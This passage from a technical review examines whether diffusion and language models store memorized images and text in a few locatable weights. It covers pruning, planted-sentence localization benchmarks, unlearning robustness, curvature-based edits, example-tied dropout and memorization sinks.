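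The conclusion of the 2026 version includes a more careful claim, that the experiments found no evidence of locality. This is weaker than claiming that memorization is distributed, because the methods could have missed the right weights. The July 2025 title probably fits the evidence best.

Not all researchers have adopted the newer view. In May 2026, Kim and Lee still summarized the 2024 work as finding that memorization is "typically localized within specific model parameters or neurons".

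### Spiky activations

Kowalczuk and colleagues' own explanation is that pruning closes only one pathway to a "spiky" internal state, in which a few activations are very large. This is close to the idea of many routes.

The idea comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*. They analysed a small network that removes noise from a picture x in two steps:

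f(x) = W₂ [W₁ᵀx]₊

The brackets with a plus sign set negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₁ holds the input weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds what that neuron adds to the output.

Suppose the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and every pair of images has a negative inner product, so that they point in clearly different directions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the training loss then has a local minimum in which each image occupies a single column:

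W₁ = W₂ = (r₁x₁, r₂x₂, …, r_n x_n, 0, …, 0)

Here r₁ to r_n are scaling factors. A noisy version of a training image strongly activates its own neuron and hardly any others, which produces the spike. When the network trains on many varied examples, it learns their general statistics instead, and an image activates many neurons moderately.

They also proved that the two can coexist. If some images are duplicated and the rest of the data are varied, each duplicated image can occupy its own column while the other columns learn general statistics. Stable Diffusion's training data were similar, in that many of the images it memorized had numerous duplicates.

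Storage locality is true in the version where every image has its own column. After the column for image x₁ is deleted, every output is a sum of the remaining images with nonnegative coefficients. Those images all have negative inner products with x₁, so no output can have a positive one. No input can therefore bring x₁ back, and the other memorized images are hardly affected because they did not use that column's neuron.

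But memorization does not require this arrangement. One column c can be replaced in both matrices with 100 columns, each equal to c/10, without changing the network's output. Each new neuron has a tenth of the old activation and multiplies it by a tenth of the old output weights, so the 100 neurons together produce the same output as the original one. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, so the training penalty on large weights is the same for both versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such denser solutions exist, but argue that common optimizers such as Adam tend to find the sparse one. When they trained the network on five photographs of faces, the faces appeared in individual columns.

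They also found spiky activations in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They measured spikiness by the standard deviation of the activations, and this detected 96% of 500 memorized images with 1% false alarms, without needing the captions. This suggests that the spikes do not depend on the caption's route, which is what we would expect if the routes lead to a common store.

However, the standard deviation can be nearly the same whether activation is concentrated in one neuron or spread over a hundred. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a single activation of 1 with the rest at zero gives a standard deviation of 0.01000. Replacing it with 100 activations of 0.1, as in the example above, gives 0.00995. Zhang and colleagues also show individual examples with a few very large activations. These are better evidence of concentration, but they don't establish how few neurons are typically involved.

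The timing of the measurement is another problem, because they measured the activations at a low noise level, when the network's input already contains most of the picture. A spike at that point may show that the network responds strongly to a familiar picture, but not which weights produced the picture from pure noise. In the two-layer network, the same column both responds to the picture and produces it, but in a U-Net, different weights could be responsible for each.

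Another experiment does fit the idea that many inputs can reach the same memorized state. Zhang and colleagues changed the style of pictures by adding a vector to the model's activations. As they increased the vector's strength, ordinary pictures changed smoothly, but memorized pictures changed abruptly, as if at a threshold. If the memorized state is stable in this way, an embedding does not have to be exact to lead to it.

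Spiky activations make it more plausible that many triggers lead to one compact store, but they don't establish it. That would require showing that different triggers for an image produce the same spike, and that disabling the neurons in that spike stops all of those triggers from reproducing the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues report neither test.

### An experiment that could decide

The most direct approach is to look for the smallest set of weights whose removal stops every trigger, while keeping the quality of other images fixed. Let m be a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, and let k(m) be the number of zeros. The task is then to

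minimize k(m), subject to R(m) ≤ R₀ and Q(m) ≤ Q₀

R(m) is the share of attempts in which a new search recovers the image from the pruned model. R₀ is the same rate on the same pruned model for comparable images that the model has not memorized. Q(m) measures the damage to other images, including those from prompts closely related to the memorized one, and Q₀ is the most damage allowed.

Trying every possible set of weights is out of the question, but researchers could approximate the answer:

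1. Collect many triggers for one image, from its caption, from ordinary prompts and from random starts.
2. Give every weight in the U-Net, including the convolutional and self-attention layers, an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. Use gradient descent to push as many factors as possible towards 1 while stopping all the triggers and preserving other images.
3. Delete the weights whose factors end up near 0, search for new triggers on the pruned model, and add any that work to the collection.
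4. Repeat until the search recovers the memorized image no more often than comparable images that were never memorized.

The repeated NeMo experiment used a similar loop, but it searched only the value layers and chose neurons by their activations for one trigger at a time. Searching the whole U-Net against all triggers at once would make the method much less likely to keep cutting one route to the memorized image after another.

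If the image has a compact store with many routes to it, the procedure should end with a small set of weights whose deletion stops every trigger from producing the image. If that set lies in the convolutional or self-attention layers, the earlier methods searched the wrong layers. If there are several copies, deleting the first group of weights should stop some triggers and leave others working until the procedure finds the remaining groups. If storage is distributed, the set should keep growing until deleting it degrades other images too much.

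Whether a set of weights is "small" should be judged relative to the size of the U-Net. A compressed picture has 16,384 numbers, so even a compact store might take tens of thousands of weights. That would be far more than NeMo usually disables, but 20,000 weights are only 0.0025% of the U-Net. If storing the picture took 10% of all weights, it would be hard to call the storage local. Between these two cases, locality would be a matter of degree.

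A positive result would be more conclusive than a negative one. Finding a small set of weights that stops every trigger when pruned would establish storage locality for that image, at least against the searches used. Failing to find one could mean that no such set exists or that gradient descent missed it. To distinguish these, researchers could first test the procedure on a model in which they had confined an image to known weights. If it failed to find those weights, its failure on Stable Diffusion would be weak evidence about how the image is stored.

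## Can memorized text be located in language models?

Memorized text can be located only partly in language models. Researchers can find components that a model needs to reproduce a passage when given its usual opening. But no study so far has found a small set of weights whose removal completely erases one passage and leaves other memorized passages intact. The dispute over images is at much the same point. In a check that the diffusion studies lack, researchers have trained sentences into chosen weights of a language model and then tested whether their methods could find those weights.

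A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and greedy decoding always selects the most probable one. To test for memorization, researchers split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation, give the model the prefix, and check whether it produces the continuation word for word. The models in these studies are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately.

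### Finding weights that the researchers chose

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, searched the feed-forward blocks, which earlier work had described as the model's memory. Such a block turns its input x into activations h and then into an output o:

h = σ(Wx),  o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_n v_n

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron i adds a fixed vector v_i to the output, scaled by its activation h_i.

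Their first benchmark plants a sentence in known neurons:

1. Take a sentence that the model cannot have seen, such as a definition of the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, written after the model's training data ended.
2. Choose 1% or 0.1% of the vectors v at random, from all layers.
3. Train only those vectors until the model has learned the sentence almost perfectly.
4. Run a localization method and count how many of the chosen neurons it finds.

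They did this for 156 sentences, each with its own copy of the model and its own choice of neurons, and compared five methods:

- Zero-out disables one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients raises the activations from zero to their normal values and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Activations multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its vector v.
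- Slimming learns a scaling factor for every neuron. A penalty pushes the factors towards zero while the model still has to predict the sentence.
- Hard Concrete does the same, but pushes each factor close to either 0 or 1.

The second benchmark, the deletion test, uses passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, about 500 for each of two Pythia models. Chang and colleagues disabled the neurons that a method selected for one passage, then measured the share of tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the other memorized ones. The table shows both benchmarks for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the planting test, 0.1% of neurons held the sentence. In the deletion test, they disabled 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest. Losses are in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of nearly 100%.

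| Method | Planted neurons found, selecting 0.1% | Planted neurons found, selecting 0.5% | Accuracy lost, target passage | Accuracy lost, other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
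| random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods do far better than chance. Hard Concrete and Slimming do best, probably because they weigh all the neurons together. Testing neurons one at a time misses cases where a second neuron can stand in for the first. The two benchmarks rank the methods in only roughly the same order, although Chang and colleagues report that the order is the same. In this model, Activations finds more planted neurons than Integrated gradients or Zero-out but comes last in the deletion test.

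The Activations result matters for the image dispute because Wanda applies nearly the same score to single weights. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 1% of the neurons and had each method select 1% of all neurons, Activations found 7.8% of the planted ones and Slimming found 37.0%. A U-Net is a different kind of network, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they make it more likely that Wanda could miss a compact store of an image.

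None of the methods was both thorough and specific. In the larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, disabling the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete reduced accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and by an average of 14.7 points on the other memorized passages. Disabling those chosen by integrated gradients caused smaller drops on both, 32.3 points on the target and 4.9 points on the others.

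In another model, GPT2-XL, the side effects were mostly on related text. Disabling the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The same question arises for the NeMo neuron that affects several podcast covers.

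In GPT2-XL, disabling 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in each of 47 layers erased much more of the target passage than disabling the same total number in a single layer. The one exception was layer 1, where disabling neurons also damaged all the other memorized passages. So a passage depends on neurons in many layers, although some of those neurons may only pass a signal along.

The planting test shows that these methods can find a compact store when one exists, but the researchers forced the sentence into the weights they had picked, so the test doesn't show that ordinary training produces compact stores. The deletion test uses only the original prefix, so it has the same weakness as the 2024 experiments on images.

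### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied one small model, the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. For each weight, they computed the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss on the continuation responds to a small change in that weight. Gradients were smaller overall for memorized paragraphs than for others, but more concentrated in the lower layers, those nearest the input.

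Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mainly to the rarest words in the prefix, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency rank and the attention it receives. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. If so, the head identifies the paragraph, and the text itself could be stored anywhere later in the model. The neurons that NeMo finds seem to have a similar role for images.

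The prefix experiments fit this idea. Replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened one memorized continuation by 45 of its 50 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. On average, however, such replacements disturbed memorized paragraphs less than other paragraphs, and most left the memorized text intact.

Stoehr and colleagues then tried to remove memorized paragraphs from the model. They trained it to predict a memorized paragraph badly while keeping its output on other paragraphs the same, and changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorized text than training all the weights did, and affected the other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work. However, it was still hard to remove memorized paragraphs without affecting others, and even harder to replace them with a chosen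 alternative.

The single-head result seems to hold only in small models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (September 2026) disabled attention heads one at a time in Pythia models. In the model with one billion parameters, disabling head 0 in layer 0 left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable. It also raised the average loss on other text by about 0.25, which is a rise of about 28% in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more parameters, which may have several heads that do the same job. (The paper describes the 2024 study as having fine-tuned a single head, but that study fine-tuned the top 0.1% of weights, wherever they were in the model.)

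### A successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

It is risky to treat the unlearning result as proof that the high-gradient weights hold the text, for reasons Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already shown in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied facts, such as the country in which a university is located, instead of passages. Their study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had learned.

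To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original internal state at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the right answer recovered:

tracing effect = p(correct answer | noisy subject, restored state) − p(correct answer | noisy subject)

A large effect suggests that the restored state carries the fact. They then used ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward weight matrix, to make the model give a new, false answer. They edited several layers separately and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer.

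The tracing effect and editing success were practically unrelated. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to unlearning. In those tests, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

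ROME reached an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it worked even at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The paper's explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, success in changing an output is weak evidence of where the original information was stored.

This also weakens the fine-tuning evidence from GPT-Neo. A small change to a weight with a large gradient has a large effect on the loss, so training such weights should work well whether they store the paragraph or only influence it. Chang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting neurons to zero, which can override much less than training can. But setting neurons to zero can still block access to the text without erasing it, as NeMo seems to do for images.

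Memorized passages may also differ from facts because their wording is fixed, while a model can express a fact in many ways. The result for facts is therefore a reason for caution about the method more than direct evidence about verbatim text.

### Triggers that move along the text

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two copies of the same partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data. Only one copy also saw new passages, which were inserted at regular intervals and came from web pages published after the original training data ended. The researchers therefore knew that only one model had learned the passages, but they neither chose nor knew which weights stored them.

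Huang and colleagues first tested whether the prefix triggers the whole passage at once. As the model generated the passage, they replaced its internal state at one prefix token and one layer with the state from unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed. Many tokens in the passage did not depend on the prefix at all. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one. Dependence on the prefix also became less common as the passage went on. The researchers conclude that no single internal state encodes the whole passage.

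This is good evidence about what triggers memorized text, but weaker evidence about where the text is stored. Once the model has produced the first ten tokens of a passage, those tokens can prompt the eleventh, so a token can be independent of the prefix and still come from memory. As with the scattered embeddings in Stable Diffusion, triggers can be spread out even if the weights that store the memorized content are not.

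The second experiment comes closer to the weights. They copied internal states from the model that had learned the passage into the one that had not. This could make the second model produce the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never four. For each feed-forward block, they then compared three success rates. In p_out, the second model received the block's output from the first model. In p_in, it received only the block's input and computed the output with its own weights. In p_none, it received neither. The ratio

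R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

gives the share of the block's contribution that the second model's weights can supply, although they never learned the passage. Huang and colleagues did the same for attention.

R was above 50% in most layers, from which Huang and colleagues infer that memorization depends heavily on general language ability. It was only about 30% in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 and in the attention of layers 1 and 4. There, about 70% of the contribution depended on weights that had changed during training on the passages, and Huang and colleagues accept that these layers probably store memorized information. Their results are therefore more compatible with locality than their abstract suggests. The abstract says the findings challenge the idea that specific weights store memorized text. This experiment used only the smallest model, which has 160 million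 parameters.

The model without the passages also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly, so some of what looks like recall is ordinary prediction. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) treats guessed text as a separate category from text that a model recalls after seeing it many times. No weights need to store the guessed text, so removing it would damage the model's general ability.

### Changing the prompt after unlearning

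Huang and colleagues also tested whether unlearning lasts when the prompt changes. They returned to GPT-Neo 125M and its memorized paragraphs and applied three methods from the two localization studies. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict a paragraph badly, sparse fine-tuning does the same but changes only a few weights, and pruning disables neurons.

For each paragraph, they wrote about a thousand variants of the prefix. Some started or ended at a different point in the text, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average length of the longest exact match with the 50-token continuation.

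| Method | Original prefix | Shifted prefixes | Reworded prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of paragraphs the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Pruning was more robust, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when given the altered prefixes.

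The figures for the variants take the best result from many attempts, so some increase would be likely anyway. Some of the shifted prefixes also contained up to 20 tokens of the continuation. These two factors probably explain part of the rise, but a full 50-token match is hard to explain without memorization unless the text is standard boilerplate. A model that had never seen the paragraphs would have provided a baseline. Huang and colleagues had such models for their planted passages, but not for this test.

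Anyone can type these variants, but the searches on pruned Stable Diffusion models found no prompt that worked. This suggests that the unlearning methods for text protect less against ordinary users than pruning does for images.

### Lower layers, last layers or all of them

Studies of text disagree about which layers matter for memorization. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, looked at a simpler kind of memorization. They mislabeled 15% of the training examples in 12 classification tasks and trained four small models until the models had learned the wrong labels too. Then they replaced some layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

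Replacing one layer rarely undid much of the memorization. In most cases, the model's error on the wrong labels stayed below 15% of what replacing all 12 layers would give. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, undoing the memorization completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers. The layers that mattered most varied by task. They conclude that the layers gradually shift an example towards its wrong label.

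They also planted the wrong labels in two chosen layers to check their methods. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right layers almost every time. Gradients ranked one of the right layers first only a little over 60% of the time, and on Pythia they barely beat guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about the gradient evidence from GPT-Neo, though learning a wrong label is a much smaller task than learning a paragraph.

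*Guess or Recall?* reports that short-range attention in the last layers controls the exact decoding of memorized tokens. This need not contradict the evidence for lower layers. Lower layers could recognize a passage from its rare words, and later layers could use the last few tokens to determine the exact wording. The paper analyses attention patterns, which the model computes anew for each input, so it does not directly show which trained weights hold the text.

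Eichin and colleagues traced memorization through training instead of inferring it from the finished model. For a memorized passage x, they calculated how much the weight update from a training example would change the loss on x:

influence = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the update, and u is the part of the update that comes from the training example. A negative influence means the example makes x easier to predict. Summing these effects separately for each layer and each weight showed that the effect of a passage on its own prediction was spread over the network, but strongest in the lower layers and the feed-forward blocks.

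They then set the weights with the strongest influence to zero. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, removing fewer than 20,000 weights, or 0.002% of those outside the embedding layers, stopped the model from exactly reproducing any of the 64 test sequences. The loss on other text rose by less than 0.1. This is the smallest set of weights that any of these studies has found for so many passages at once, and the best recent evidence for locality in language models.

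This result is still evidence about known prompts, because Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 sequences on which they tested the result. They say that the robustness of the intervention remains unclear. Their test for removal is also easy to pass, because a sequence counts as extractable only if the model gets all 32 tokens of the continuation right. A damaged model that still got each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce most of the text but get all 32 tokens right only 0.9³² ≈ 3% of the time.

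Another result suggests that memorized text does not all behave alike. For sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other data kept weakening the model's memory of them, especially in the lower layers, so the model needed the repeats to retain them. Rarer memorized sequences showed little of this effect. Many of the known memorized images in Stable Diffusion had numerous duplicates, so a finding about them might not hold for images memorized from a few copies.

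### Directions instead of neurons

The methods described so far all look for particular neurons, attention heads or weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for directions in weight space, which are patterns of change across many weights at once.

Suppose a neuron has the input weights (3, 1). Ordinary text gives it the inputs (1, 1), for an output of 4, and a memorized passage gives it (1, −1), for an output of 2. Deleting the first weight changes the two outputs to 1 and −1, and deleting the second changes them both to 3. Neither deletion removes the response to the passage while leaving ordinary text alone. But the weights can also be written as

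(3, 1) = 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1)

Dropping the second part leaves (2, 2), so ordinary text still gives 4 but the passage now gives 0. The memory lies along a single direction, although that direction involves every weight.

To find such directions in a real model, Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts rely on has high curvature on average. One that matters only for a single memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage, but it is almost flat when averaged over all text. The method has four steps:

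1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For a weight matrix W, record the inputs a and the gradients g at its outputs.
2. Compute the average products A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Find the eigenvectors v_j of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of G, with eigenvalues λ_i.
3. Write W as a sum of components C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j. The estimated curvature of each component is λ_i μ_j.
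4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

They applied this to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and compared it with Balanced Subnet, a method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to delete. The first two columns show the share of memorized texts that the model still reproduced exactly. Neither method had used these texts to choose what to delete, and the quotations were of a different kind from the passages on Balanced Subnet's list.

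| Edit | Web passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

Deleting individual weights worked well on passages similar to those on the list but left most of the quotations intact. Removing directions generalized much better and needed a list only to choose the layers. This supports the idea that individual weights are the wrong unit for locating memorized text.

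However, the edit removes a whole class of components without locating any one passage. The discarded 40% of curvature probably includes most of the directions in these matrices, since a few directions usually account for much of the total. The edit also raised perplexity by 20%, and the model kept only 66–74% of its score on arithmetic and 74–86% on recalling facts, though it kept at least 95% on logical reasoning. In one school math problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

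Shifting the prefix raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so some memorized text remained accessible. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed it and expect it could return after further training. They too think memorization is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

Failing to find a few decisive weights in an image model does not rule out a few decisive directions. NeMo and Wanda delete neurons or single weights, so neither could remove a direction like the one in the example without also damaging other images. A model that stored an image in such a direction would not meet the definition of storage locality, which requires a few weights, even though the image took up very little of the model's capacity.

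### How far the comparison with images goes

In both language models and text-to-image diffusion models, disabling a small part of the model stops it from reproducing memorized content when given the known prompt, but other inputs often bring the copy back. Text and images differ in ways that affect what we can conclude from such a recovery.

Language model prompts are made of discrete tokens, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token holds at most 16 bits. If changing one word in a prefix makes the model reproduce a whole paragraph, that word cannot have supplied the paragraph. An adversarial embedding for Stable Diffusion, by contrast, is large enough to encode the entire image. The same kind of search on a language model's embeddings would be even harder to interpret. A 50-token continuation contains no more than about 800 bits, and the 768 numbers that represent a single token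 in GPT-Neo 125M could encode it many times over.

A paragraph of text may also be small enough to fit in a single neuron. A feed-forward neuron in GPT-Neo 125M has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, which in principle is ample for 800 bits. The size argument against storing an image in one neuron therefore doesn't apply to a paragraph, but there is no direct evidence that models store paragraphs this way.

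A language model also generates a passage one token at a time, so one wrong token can lead it away from the rest of the passage, even if prompting it with a later part can still recover what follows. A diffusion model updates the whole image at every step, so a small early error probably does less harm. Exact copying is therefore easier to disrupt in text than in images, and disrupting it is weaker evidence that the memorized text has been removed.

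The language-model studies differ from the image studies most in their controls. Chang and colleagues knew which weights held their sentences, and Huang and colleagues had a matching model that had not been trained on their passages. The image studies have neither control. Chavhan and colleagues trained new photographs into Stable Diffusion, but they did not restrict which weights the training could change.

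Researchers could apply the planting test to Stable Diffusion by training a new image into a few chosen weights and checking whether NeMo and Wanda select those weights. Even if both did, the result might not carry over to Webster's images, because an image added to a finished model may be stored differently from one learned with the rest of the training data. Memorization sinks and example-tied dropout come closer to ordinary learning because they reserve neurons for memorized examples during training.

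## Can training confine memorization to chosen weights?

Training can confine much of what a model memorizes to weights that researchers choose in advance, at least in image classifiers and language models. The method came from a study of where models store memorized examples during ordinary training.

### Wrong labels in image classifiers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the images in three standard datasets, then trained classifiers on those datasets. Nothing in a mislabeled image predicts its wrong label, so a classifier that outputs that label has almost certainly memorized the example.

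The researchers first looked for the layer that had memorized the wrong labels. They replaced one layer of the finished network with the same layer from earlier in training, before the network had learned most of those labels. The network usually still gave the wrong labels, even when the replaced layer was one of the last, where earlier work had placed memorization. They also reset single layers and retrained them on correctly labeled pictures only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them, so the other layers must already have held enough information to produce them.

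Then they removed neurons one at a time. At each step they zeroed the neuron with the largest gradient of

loss on the chosen picture − average loss on the training set

and stopped when the network's answer changed. Mislabeled pictures needed 5.1 removals on average and correctly labeled ones 15.7. The neurons were spread over several layers.

Maini and colleagues conclude that memorization is confined to a few neurons. The difference may also arise partly because the rest of the network presumably favors the correct label, so a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" is a whole channel, which can have thousands of weights. They tested each removal on the same picture with a little noise added, so the result corresponds to prompt-level locality.

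### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Maini and colleagues instead tied the choice of neurons to the example:

1. In every layer, make a fixed share of the neurons "generalization neurons", which are always on.
2. Assign each training example a small fixed subset of the remaining "memorization neurons".
3. Whenever that example comes up in training, switch on its own subset and switch off the other memorization neurons.
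4. After training, switch off all the memorization neurons.

The table gives the network's accuracy before and after the last step. For mislabeled pictures, "accuracy" means giving the wrong label from training.

| Data | Mislabeled, before | Mislabeled, after | Correctly labeled, before | Correctly labeled, after | Test set, before | Test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
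| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

The small remainders are about what a network with no memory of the wrong labels would produce by accident. After the removal, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3% of test pictures. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, it would predict any particular wrong label about 1.9% of the time (17.3 / 9). The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN.

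Test accuracy rises slightly. But these figures compare two states of the same network, so they don't show how its accuracy compares with that of an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy on correctly labeled training pictures falls, by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10. Most of the pictures the network now gets wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original collection, so the memorization neurons had also learned some unusual but legitimate examples.

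With ordinary dropout, a comparable network still gave 99.5% of the wrong labels, so the fixed link between example and neurons seems to be what confines the memorization. It is unclear how far this carries over to pictures, because one label out of ten holds only 3.3 bits of information, far less than a picture.

### Why repeated text is hard to separate

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied the idea to language models. They first trained models in the usual way on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus 100 items repeated 128 times each. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and stories with random tokens attached in the other. They then tried to delete the memorized text with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the localization methods that Chang and colleagues tested. Removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing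 random tokens did. Integrated gradients removed the random tokens well but the ordinary stories poorly.

Their explanation is that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same features it uses for all text. They prove, for a two-layer linear network and under several assumptions, that gradient descent does not end at a solution that keeps memorization separate from these general features. This is because gradient descent tends toward small weights. A smaller example shows the same effect.

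Suppose a linear model has three weights, one for a feature that all texts share and one for each of two texts' private signatures. An ordinary text has the input (1, 1, 0) and should give 1. A repeated text has the input (1, 0, 1) and should give 2. Trained from zero on the ordinary text alone, gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Setting the third weight to 1.5 would then fit the repeated text without changing the other two. But gradient descent on both texts ends at (1, 0, 1), because it finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and that sum is 2 for (1, 0, 1) and 2.75 for (0.5, 0.5, 1.5).

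The repeated text has doubled the shared weight. Deleting the third weight leaves (1, 0, 0), so the output for a new text with only the shared feature is 1 instead of 0.5. Correcting this would mean changing the shared weight, which every text uses.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memorization by letting repeated sequences update only one group of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text update only the rest. This made the model worse even before any neurons were deleted, because most neurons no longer learned from the repeated text. Deleting the memorization neurons did further harm, which grew during training. Those neurons had been active while the model processed other text, so the remaining neurons had adapted to their output.

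### Memorization sinks

Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the experiments on stories, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward block were shared and learned from everything. The other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each sequence had an identity number, which seeded a random generator that switched on 30% of the pool, always the same 30% for that sequence. (*Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) had already generated masks from seeds in this way, to estimate how much single examples affect a model.)

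Therefore, no sequence has neurons of its own. Two sequences share 30% of their sinks on average, and only the combination of sinks is unique to each sequence.

Nothing in this procedure forbids the shared neurons to memorize. They mostly don't because other text interferes. Between two appearances of a repeated sequence, the model trains on many other texts, and each of them slightly weakens the memory. In outline, Ghosal and colleagues' analysis of a simplified layer gives

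memory left ≈ k · a − q · (N − k) · b

where k is the number of times the sequence appears among N training steps, a is what one appearance adds, b is what one other step takes away, and q is the share of other steps in which the neurons are active. For shared neurons q is 1, and for sinks it is 0.3. In the experiment with repeated stories, k was 128 and there were about 32,700 other sequences. Suppose each of them undid 1/200 of what one appearance added. The shared neurons would lose 163 units and gain 128, so nothing would remain, while the sinks would lose 49 and keep 79. Once the sinks predict the sequence well, its loss is low and the shared neurons have little left to learn from it.

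Eichin and colleagues found such interference mainly for heavily duplicated sequences, so sinks may work less well for text or images that a model memorizes from a few copies.

Switching off all the sinks after training raised the loss on the repeated stories from near zero to about two-thirds of the loss for a model trained without the repeats. The loss on new stories stayed about the same as with ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The removal was much less complete than with the wrong labels. Loss is an average over tokens, so it does not measure how many passages the model could still recite.

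The method also requires the developer to train a larger network than the one finally used, and the loss on new text rises more in small models. Each sequence needs a consistent identity across its repeats. The method still worked when 10% of a sequence's repeats had a wrong identity, but it worked much less well at 50%.

### Switching off one source

Switching off every sink removes all the memorization the sinks hold, but a person who asks a developer to delete one photograph needs something more selective. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assigned sinks to sources instead of sequences. In their largest test, each of about six million Wikipedia articles was a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks.

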